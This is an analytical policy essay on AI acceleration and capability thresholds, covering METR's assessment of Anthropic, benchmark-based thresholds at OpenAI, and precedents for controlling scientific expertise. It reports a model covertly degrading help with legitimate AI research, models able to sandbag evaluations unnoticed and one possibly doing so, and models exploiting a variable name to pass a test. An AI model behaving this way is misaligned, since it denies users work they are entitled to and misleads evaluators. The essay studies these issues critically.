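Because of the redactions, outsiders have only the public numbers to go on. These don't show whether Anthropic had doubled its pace, since the published interval extends both below and above two. METR's overall judgement was that the pace had roughly doubled, though it said it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Believing the central figure depends partly on METR's reputation, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

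The benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how well the finding applies to messier work. Lorica still thinks the finding is significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

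### The November decision

Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later, but on different grounds. The company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, disclosed the decision in an amendment to its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold.

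Anthropic said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this, because a doubling counts if the company either observes or expects it. This rule makes sense because a company that waited for a new model's test scores to reveal faster progress would be making safety decisions about research it had finished months earlier.

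Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation because the company didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR saw forecasts but left them out of its published assessment.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, is dated November 9. In it, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain," and did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. This is consistent with the decision in the prospectus, which was about the direction of the whole company rather than one model.

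Anthropic's threshold is an odd basis for restricting a model because it concerns the company's pace of progress. Hazard thresholds usually describe what a particular model can do, so the company knows which model to hold back. A company's pace of progress depends on its staff, its computers and several models at once, some of which it may never release. Anthropic met the threshold without being able to identify a model that had crossed it.

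### What the threshold required

Most measures in Anthropic's policy concern the company's own conduct. Anthropic plans to complete a set of "moonshot" security projects meant to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It plans to systematically test how Claude tends to behave, including by trying to examine its internals and provoke bad behaviour. It will publish reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

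Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026, seven months before it declared that it had met the threshold.

One of Anthropic's plans does concern deployment. The company wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. That would make existing restrictions harder to evade but wouldn't create a new one.

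Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that neither using its products nor stealing its models will make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the developer's chief executive. Anthropic expects this to involve measures similar to those it uses against chemical and biological weapons, which include restrictions on what models will do, but to a higher standard.

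A company that followed this recommendation might well have to restrict a very capable model. But Anthropic promises to follow its recommendations for the industry only in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are too.

The November decision did not require Anthropic to withdraw a model, block a subject or limit who could use its products. The company said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy allows it to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but doesn't require one here. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

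Critics can reasonably find this weak. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down in September, while METR was studying how fast the company was moving. But restricting ordinary users, for example by refusing to help a student with a failed experiment, would probably not have slowed the acceleration that METR measured, because it came from Anthropic's own researchers using the company's models on its own computers.

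### The block on language-model development

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly weakened the help that outside users received with developing frontier language models. Reports differ on whether this affected 0.03% or 0.05% of the model's traffic.

The block fits the argument in Anthropic's policy that AI research is dangerous because it could bring on the other threats sooner. Many of the people affected would have had no harmful purpose, and their requests would not have involved weapons or hacking. This makes the block a better precedent for a general research trigger than Fable 5's much broader restrictions on biology, which Anthropic justifies by the danger of biological weapons.

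The AI researchers Nathan Lambert, Jeremy Howard and Behnam Neyshabur objected, as did the policy writer Dean Ball.

The secrecy is harder to defend than the block. Suppose a doctoral student asks a model to implement a new training method, gets a subtly poor version, and finds that the method doesn't work. The student may abandon a good idea. If the model had refused, the student would have lost an afternoon and switched to another model. Covert weakening also interferes with independent testing, because an outside evaluator measuring Fable 5's skill at AI research could get a score that was too low and have no way of knowing.

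Secrecy has some security value, because people who know that a system has blocked them can reword the request until it gets through. But secrecy only helps if most of the people affected are adversaries, and here most of them were probably doing ordinary AI research.

Anthropic then replaced the covert measure with a visible fallback, and the block remains in force in that form.

Even so, the block applies only to outsiders, while Anthropic's own staff rely on similar help to speed up their work. If the danger is that AI progress as a whole will become too fast to control, a block that exempts the company that has just doubled its pace only partly addresses it. The block may still slow other developers, including less careful ones, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence. But in both cases, what Anthropic presents as caution also protects it from competitors, and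 outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

### Whether the argument extends to other sciences

A feedback loop sets AI research apart. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks it into stages: better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. If each round gives a larger boost than the one before, progress keeps accelerating even without more computing power.

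Nobody knows whether the loop is that strong. Davidson thinks METR's findings make it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but is less sure that explosive acceleration would follow. A doubling of speed suggests that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't yet cancelled out the benefit of extra labour, though it still could. Cotra is more alarmed, and argues that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

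Advances in chemistry do little or nothing to improve the model that makes them. A model that discovers a better battery material does not become a better chemist. Similarly, faster ecology research might help people learn sooner why a fish population is collapsing, but it would not make the next discovery easier for the model. Without that feedback, society has time to react to one advance before the next, so there is much less reason to restrict a model before anyone can name the harm.

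A few fields feed back into AI indirectly. Better chips allow companies to train stronger models, and cheaper energy allows them to run more of them. Anthropic's block on chip design can be understood as extending restrictions on this feedback loop from software to hardware. But the loop takes longer in fields further from AI development, because someone has to build a factory or a power station before a discovery affects the next model.

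Anthropic's policy contains a second argument that doesn't depend on feedback. Very fast progress in weapons or robotics could give one country or company a sudden advantage, and the resulting instability might be dangerous even if the technology worked as intended. This could justify monitoring research ability in several sciences, but the argument covers strategically important fields and gives little reason to restrict a model for its skill in ecology. It is also untested as a trigger for restrictions outside AI research.

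The precedent better supports using research ability as an early warning. AI research is the field where general skill could most directly lead to catastrophe, and Anthropic's threshold there led to more security, monitoring and outside review. Its reviewers thought the immediate risk from the July models was low. Anyone who wants to restrict models for general research ability would have to explain why chemistry or ecology calls for a stricter response than AI research has received.

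Supporters of restrictions could answer that AI research should have received a stricter response too. A company about to sell shares has an interest in concluding that it can meet a safety threshold and keep releasing products, so Anthropic's choice is weak evidence of what a disinterested regulator would have done.

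## Can a threshold be set that useful models would not all cross?

Using research ability to trigger a restriction, or only an early warning, requires a threshold high enough that ordinary useful models don't cross it and low enough that dangerous ones do. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that such a threshold is hard to find and doesn't last. Its cheapest models now get the same biology rating as much stronger ones, and its highest cybersecurity threshold separated its flagship from the next model down for only eleven weeks.

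### How evaluators measure research ability

No single test covers all of research ability, so evaluators combine several kinds of evidence. The table gives one example of each. The exam scores come from a summary by the Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, and the next three rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The last row is the Active Site trial with novices.

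| Kind of evidence | Example | Latest scores | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Humanity's Last Exam: very hard questions from many fields, answered with tools | Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%, Claude Opus 5 63.6%, GPT-6 Astra 57.2% | About a third |
| Data analysis | Predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble around their DNA | GPT-6 Astra 0.528, where 1 is perfect | A lot |
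| Replication | ReproBAIT: rebuilding biological AI models from published papers | GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance | Little |
| Long research problems | Finding 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments | GPT-6 Astra 78% | About a fifth |
| People using models | Laboratory tasks with and without AI | No detectable difference (mid-2025 models) | No fixed ceiling |

Models approach the maximum score on question sets faster than on other kinds of test. On GPQA, a set of science questions written by PhD experts, GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023, and two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%, well above the experts' 70%. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. But doing well on exams evidently did not make a model equally good at research, at least in December 2025,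 when OpenAI introduced a newer set called FrontierScience. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on its olympiad-style questions but only 25% on its pieces of real research.

Scores on the data-analysis test have barely changed. A model receives laboratory measurements for 5,000 variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, and has to rank 1,100 more. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol all scored between 0.528 and 0.534, although Astra was far ahead of the others in cybersecurity.

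Replication scores can depend heavily on the version of the test. In June, SecureBio reported that a version of GPT-5.6 without biological safeguards scored 85% on ReproBAIT. In September, it reported a score of 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the six tasks it used for Astra. Either the tasks or the version of the model had probably changed. An 80% threshold would have restricted GPT-5.6 in June but not in September.

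The bugs in the debugging test originally took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, so the test comes fairly close to everyday research. But researchers also have to choose which experiment to run next, and in LabBench, described earlier, the best agents met only about 40% of the criteria for making that choice.

Studies of working scientists would provide the most direct evidence, but companies have mostly relied on surveys of their own staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, it found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research.

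OpenAI has started to test something closer to general research ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two new tests. In Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the answers against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, a model invents a method for a prediction problem in biology and gets separate marks for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI says it is testing this because an inventive model might open up dangerous lines of research that nobody can easily foresee. This reasoning is very close to the precautionary argument. For now, OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory and does not use either to set a model's rating.

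These scores measure a model's ability only if it performs as well as it can. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on a test, could do so without its monitors noticing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that its successor did slightly worse on some biology tests, and worries that it may have underperformed deliberately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes across its own biology tests and no clear improvement overall, so the newer model may simply be no better at biology. But a threshold gives a capable model a reason to score below it, and that problem will get worse if models become better at recognising tests.

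### Why useful skills raise the score

A chemist whose reaction gives a tenth of the expected yield needs the same kind of help as the student with the tomato DNA. Evaluators measure much the same skill when they test whether a model is dangerous.

For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, added realistic mistakes, and described the failed results. The model has to work out what went wrong. OpenAI treats a high score as a sign that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, because it thinks troubleshooting is one of the main things that stop novices.

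OpenAI's documentation for GPT-Rosalind-6 counts troubleshooting towards biological risk and lists medicinal chemistry and genomics under "beneficial capability evaluations." A company could try to improve only the beneficial abilities, but it would have to make a model better at drug research without also making it better at explaining failed experiments. That seems unlikely to work, and even if it did, the product would be worse.

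OpenAI set its TroubleshootingBench threshold by giving the questions to 12 PhD experts and taking their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. This method is sensible, but it means that a model crosses the threshold at about the point where a professional scientist would start to find its advice useful.

### One test with three thresholds

This table applies three thresholds to OpenAI's published TroubleshootingBench scores. OpenAI uses the lowest one, and the other two are hypothetical. "Restricted" means only that the model scored above the threshold.

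| Model (2026) | Score | Line at 36.4% | Line at 47% | Line at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | 48.0% | Restricted | Restricted | Free |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 48.4% | Restricted | Restricted | Free, or restricted if refusals count as correct |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | 45.3% | Restricted | Free | Free |
| GPT-6 Luna (September) | 38.6% | Restricted | Free | Free |
| **Number restricted** | | **4 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **0 or 1 of 4** |

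The low threshold would not have separated the models, since even Luna, the small and cheap one, is above it. GPT-5.5 was already above it before any of these models came out.

The middle line looks better, but a company using it would have restricted GPT-5.5 and not the newer GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol is below the line by 1.7 percentage points, or about three questions out of 156. GPT-5.5 also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, though OpenAI thinks that drop could be noise.

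Whether any model has crossed the high line depends on how evaluators treat refusals. Astra declined to answer many questions because OpenAI had trained it to be careful. To get an upper bound, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises Astra's score from 48.4% to 63.5%. On that measure, a model had crossed the 60% line by September 3 at the latest, but no model in the table has crossed it without the adjustment.

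Choosing a broader test doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of 50% on Humanity's Last Exam would restrict all three models in the first table, and a threshold of 70% would restrict none. A threshold of 60% would restrict the two Claude models but not GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just rated Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's real high thresholds lasted longer than these invented ones, but once one model crossed a threshold, the next could follow quickly. OpenAI wrote its current Critical threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025 and released nothing that met it for about 17 months. Astra met it in September 2026. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical. The High threshold for AI self-improvement still separates the two, with Astra above it and Sol below, but OpenAI has been selling them for less than three weeks.

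Models have not reached some existing thresholds. OpenAI set its threshold for the virus-shell test at 0.600, and its models have scored about 0.53 for several releases. Its models are also below the thresholds on its three newest tests for Critical biological ability. On one, which involves predicting whether bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals, the best score is 0.463 and the threshold is 0.75. But these are narrow tasks on which models have made little or no steady progress. A company that used them to measure general research ability would wrongly conclude that its models had hardly improved in 2026.

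The developer also chooses which tests to keep, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a new test is better or just more convenient for the developer. In September OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests for Critical biological ability and introduced three new ones. It had good reasons. In one of the old tests, a model had to find which one of five proteins would bind to a target, and some versions of Astra inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that only one would bind. Still, the company set the new thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary.

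### What happened with GPT-5.6

In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the company's High level for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covered three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the smallest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It had never before given a smaller model in a family that rating in any category.

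The evidence in biology was less clear than the rating suggests. On three of the four tests, at least one model scored above OpenAI's line, but OpenAI thought two of those three tests might be saturated. Terra, not the flagship, scored highest on one of the two possibly saturated tests, which measures unwritten laboratory knowledge. OpenAI called the rating precautionary and said further laboratory studies might change it.

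Once every model had the same rating, OpenAI could no longer use the rating to decide how to treat each one, so it matched the safeguards to what each model could do. Sol and Terra, for example, got an additional kind of classifier that monitors a model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI first released the models only to a small group of partners, but it did so at the US government's request and planned to make all three generally available within weeks.

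OpenAI released the models despite their High rating. If that rating had barred release, the public would not have had OpenAI's cheap models or its best one. A student who wanted help with a failed experiment would have had to use an older model or a competitor's.

Models with the same rating can also differ widely in ability. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High in cybersecurity, although Sol turned known software flaws into working attacks in 22.1% of trials on one benchmark, and Luna in 11.6%. In biology, both models scored above only two of the four lines, and OpenAI still treated them as High. That may well be the right decision when the tests are this uncertain, but it suggests that a rating tends to carry over to later models even when they do worse.

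### Other ways to set a threshold

Unlike a fixed (absolute) threshold, a relative threshold moves as models improve. A regulator could restrict only models that scored, say, five points above the best model already available to the public. Most of the useful models would then always be unrestricted, which solves the problem that GPT-5.6 illustrates.

But a relative threshold is not tied to danger. If each new model scored four points higher than the last, five releases would raise the public frontier by 20 points without any model crossing the threshold. Companies would also have a reason to release in small steps. One careless company could raise the threshold for all the others. So could the makers of open-weight models, which follow the leading models within months.

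A second option is to measure uplift over existing tools. In a CSIS analysis, Musheno recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model. This is the best option in principle, because it measures a change in what people can do. It works when evaluators have a particular harm in mind, since they can ask how much closer the model brings someone to causing it. General research ability isn't tied to a particular harm, so a thorough evaluator would have to repeat the comparison for every kind of user in every science.

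Uplift trials are also slow. Active Site's participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory before any analysis began. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later and GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after that. A trial that began on the day of a release would have finished shortly before the next one.

Some researchers would replace the single threshold with a series of lower ones. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking the simpler skills a model needs for a dangerous ability, and telling governments as models acquire them. That would give more warning than one threshold. But someone has to know which dangerous ability the skills lead to, so the method suits known hazards much better than unknown ones.

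Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest thing to measure. A developer knows it in advance, and outsiders can check it more easily than a test score. The European Union's AI Act uses it as a threshold. But a compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the original compute to reach the same ability. The threshold would miss that model, while still applying to a larger, less efficiently trained one that was worse at science.

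### General ability as a first screen

METR has published a template that uses general ability in a more modest way. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. It lets them avoid expensive hazard tests for as long as three things are true:

1. The model scores below set levels on cheap tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR leaves the exact numbers blank, but suggests setting them below the best models of early 2024.
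2. It scores well below experts and leading models on cheap tests related to specific dangers, such as spotting errors in laboratory procedures.
3. Nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any of these stops being true, the developer has to run full hazard tests. It repeats them at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective compute as the last one it tested. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as extra hardware. The developer adds safeguards or stops only if the tests show a dangerous ability or don't provide reasonably strong evidence against one.

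This avoids much of the threshold problem because a mistake does little harm. If the line is too low, a developer spends some time and money testing a harmless model, but no scientist loses access. The third condition also covers a specialised biology model that is bad at everything else, which a general score would miss.

The template is much less useful for frontier models. GPT-4o already scored about 86% on one of the suggested knowledge tests in 2024, and every leading model of late 2026 would exceed a threshold set at that level. The first stage would therefore always produce the same result for OpenAI or Anthropic. METR acknowledges that its second stage may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

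### What experts think about thresholds

Researchers at GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD ran the largest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
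| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| A company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
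| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted thresholds to be future-proof, the quality OpenAI's thresholds have most obviously lacked. They also strongly preferred several thresholds with different purposes to a single one. They agreed much less about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The second most divisive question in the survey was whether a capability threshold should determine if development pauses, after whether some thresholds should use training compute.

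People who worked in the private sector supported outside oversight less than everyone else did. They gave an average score of 0.50 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from the others. They also leaned slightly against using training compute to choose which systems need further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79).

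The survey is two years old, and its participants hadn't yet seen a company rate an entire family of models High. Schuett and colleagues also point out that they never asked directly whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may overstate support for them. The statement about further examining a system referred to thresholds for the probability and severity of harm, which experts might treat differently from a score for research ability.

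### If every model crosses the threshold

One reply is that a threshold can be useful even if every good model crosses it, provided that crossing it only leads to more testing to see whether the model is dangerous. The same threshold would be intolerable if crossing it also restricted deployment.

The reply is right about the consequences of mistakes, but if every leading model crosses the threshold, the rule amounts to "test every leading model," which a company could adopt without measuring research ability. OpenAI and Anthropic already run hazard tests on their new flagship models. The rule wouldn't satisfy people who accept the precautionary argument either, because they object that hazard tests miss dangers nobody has thought of, and running the same tests more often doesn't fix that. Tests like EUREKA-Bench might help a little if a jump in a model's inventiveness led evaluators to look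 for new routes to harm.

Ability scores are more useful for deciding how much testing a model needs. GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four of OpenAI's tests for High biological ability, and Sol had not reached Critical. OpenAI therefore skipped the separate Critical tests for Luna, and the comparison led to no restrictions on Luna's users.

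## How do societies control dangerous knowledge held by human scientists?

No country tests its scientists and restricts the best ones. A brilliant microbiologist doesn't need a licence to read any published paper or help any student with a failed experiment. Some people conclude that an AI model shouldn't need one either.

This argument is mostly right about how governments regulate research. They mainly control dangerous materials, the buildings that hold them and a few kinds of experiment. But governments sometimes also control what experts may learn or teach, and a model is not much like a single expert.

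### Materials and facilities

The main American control on dangerous biology is the select-agent programme, which covers a list of pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress ordered the list in 1996 because disease-causing agents seemed too easy to obtain. Congress tightened the rules after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001.

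Laboratories must register, and anyone who wants access to a listed agent must pass a background check. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the grounds for refusal, none of which concerns scientific skill. The grounds include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and suspected links to terrorism. Someone who has used marijuana in the past year also fails, even if their state allows it.

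The checks rarely lead to refusals. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about one for every 177 assessments. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations, denied access to 18 people and received no reports of theft. These figures could mean that the checks deter dangerous people, or that very few dangerous people apply. The checks are weak against trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory whose job involved working with anthrax.

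The rules seem to have made research less efficient. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* describes a study by Carnegie Mellon researchers, who counted papers published per million dollars of funding before and after the laws changed. The number fell from 17 to three for anthrax and from 14 to six for Ebola. The total number of papers rose because the government was spending much more, and some of the fall probably reflects money arriving faster than laboratories could use it. A restriction on general research ability would affect every field, while these rules applied only to a short list of organisms.

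This system doesn't cover people who never handle a listed agent, however much they know. Its coverage of materials is also incomplete. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the programme extends only to whole genomes, leaving out shorter pieces of genetic material that might also be dangerous.

### Particular experiments

Oversight of dual-use research covers experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, whatever their purpose. In the United States, it applies mostly through federal funding, and it has been unsettled since May 2025. A Biden administration policy was due to take effect on May 6, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also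 suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties.

The administration had some grounds for thinking the old system was weak. According to the American magazine Reason (2025), a government panel was supposed to review the riskiest projects but saw only a handful and allowed almost all of them.

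The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, works roughly like this:

1. Before applying for federal money, a researcher decides whether the work could lead to any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and could also seriously harm society.
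2. If the work aims at such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of producing it, the government won't fund it.
3. If the outcome is merely possible, the researcher's institution writes a risk assessment and a plan for avoiding it. An independent panel then makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days.
4. If a funded project unexpectedly starts to look dangerous, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours.

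Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules.

The policy replaces a list of pathogens with a judgement about risk. People who favour restricting AI models as a precaution similarly object that lists miss dangers nobody has thought of. But scientists now have trouble telling what the rules cover. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy too loosely or too harshly, according to an extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, for its article *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign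 collaboration*, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

Some useful pathogen research has already stopped. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended under the new US policy until agencies implemented it. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

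The policy is much more lenient toward work done on a computer. Researchers may build biological models, and even use them to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government plans to monitor AI developments but has not banned the use of AI in hazardous biology. This supports the view that governments should restrict dangerous experiments rather than research ability, although officials were writing rules for grants and may not have meant to decide how to treat powerful models.

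### Keeping basic research open

American policy has favoured open science since well before AI. The Reagan administration worried that Soviet-bloc countries were collecting useful research from American universities. It responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

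The directive keeps the results of such research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control, the government must normally impose it by classifying the information, and it should decide whether to classify before funding the research. The policy was based partly on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that universities and open scientific communication were a minor route for technology reaching the Soviet Union.

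The Defense Department later reaffirmed the principle in a memo that AAU published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. But the directive makes an exception for restrictions in other laws. For example, Congress moved all satellites, including those for research, from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, according to a 2001 handout from COGR, an association of research universities.

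Openness also leaves few options when a result looks dangerous. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts how American government advisers handled two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. They first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. When that proved unworkable, they had to choose in 2012 between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and they recommended publication. An AI company has more choice, because it can answer most questions about a subject while blocking a few.

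### Controls on expertise

The claim that nobody needs permission to acquire or share scientific skill is too strong. At least four systems require it in some circumstances.

| System | Who needs permission | What officials look at |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted data** (United States) | Anyone who wants secret information about nuclear weapons or the production of their materials | Security clearance and need for the information |
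| **Deemed exports** (United States) | People sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the country | The technology and the recipient's nationality |
| **Academic Technology Approval Scheme** (United Kingdom) | Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, except those with exempt nationalities | Whether the knowledge could help a weapons programme |
| **Training sanctions** (United Nations) | North Koreans seeking specialised training abroad, which countries must prevent | Nationality and subject |

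Restricted data is the most extreme case. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private physicist works it out at home. The law also requires Americans to get authorisation before they help produce nuclear material abroad, including through advice or training. It therefore limits whom nuclear engineers can help without limiting how skilled they can become.

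Good researchers can get around secrecy of this kind. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. The experiment supports the worry that general research ability can recreate knowledge that a government has tried to hide. It also supports controls on materials, since the physicists still had no plutonium. Secrecy also limits public debate. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere.

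Deemed-export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. The rules exempt permanent residents, refugees, published research and ordinary university courses. A foreign student can therefore learn fluid dynamics in a lecture, but a professor may need a licence to teach that student how to build a particular controlled machine.

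The separate rules on weapons technology are harsher. In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. The government can therefore punish a professor for sharing expertise, but it is hard to tell how much dangerous sharing such rules prevent. The US government also imposed export controls on Claude in June 2026.

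The British scheme, ATAS, comes closest to licensing a scientific education. Applicants from non-exempt countries need a Foreign Office certificate before they can get a visa, according to the University of Liverpool's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. The scheme began with subjects relevant to weapons of mass destruction. It now also covers advanced conventional military technology and applies to researchers as well as students, according to the University of Bath's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) for Academics/Researchers*.

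Rihab Taha's career shows why a government might want to screen foreign research students. Taha earned a doctorate on plant toxins at the University of East Anglia in the 1980s and later became a leading figure in Iraq's biological weapons programme. Much of what a doctoral student learns about planning and fixing experiments would be useful in either crop research or weapons work. But a rule strict enough to exclude everyone in Taha's position would also have excluded many students who went home to do crop research.

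Outsiders can't easily judge whether ATAS works. When a member of parliament asked how many Chinese applicants the government had rejected, a minister replied that it publishes totals but not decisions by country, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*. The minister called the scheme "country-agnostic," although it exempts some nationalities. Even a count of refusals wouldn't show how many of the rejected applicants would have worked on weapons.

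Since 2016, the United Nations Security Council has required countries to prevent specialised training of North Koreans in disciplines that could contribute to their country's nuclear or missile programmes. These include advanced physics and advanced computer simulation, which are close to general research skills. North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear weapon in 2017, so the ban came too late to keep it from learning the basics, though it may have slowed later work.

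Nationality is a crude basis for these decisions, and courts have sometimes objected. The Netherlands barred Iranians from certain courses and nuclear facilities to comply with an earlier UN measure. Its supreme court ruled in 2012 that the ban was unlawful discrimination.

None of these systems measures how good a scientist is. A mediocre North Korean physicist can't get the training that is open to a brilliant Canadian. The systems are therefore a poor precedent for restricting a model because of its general research ability, but a better one for vetting the people who use it, at least in a few sensitive subjects.

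### Paying scientists, or persuading them to stop

Governments have also tried to keep expertise from spreading by paying scientists rather than restricting them. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their pay and status, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea might hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv.

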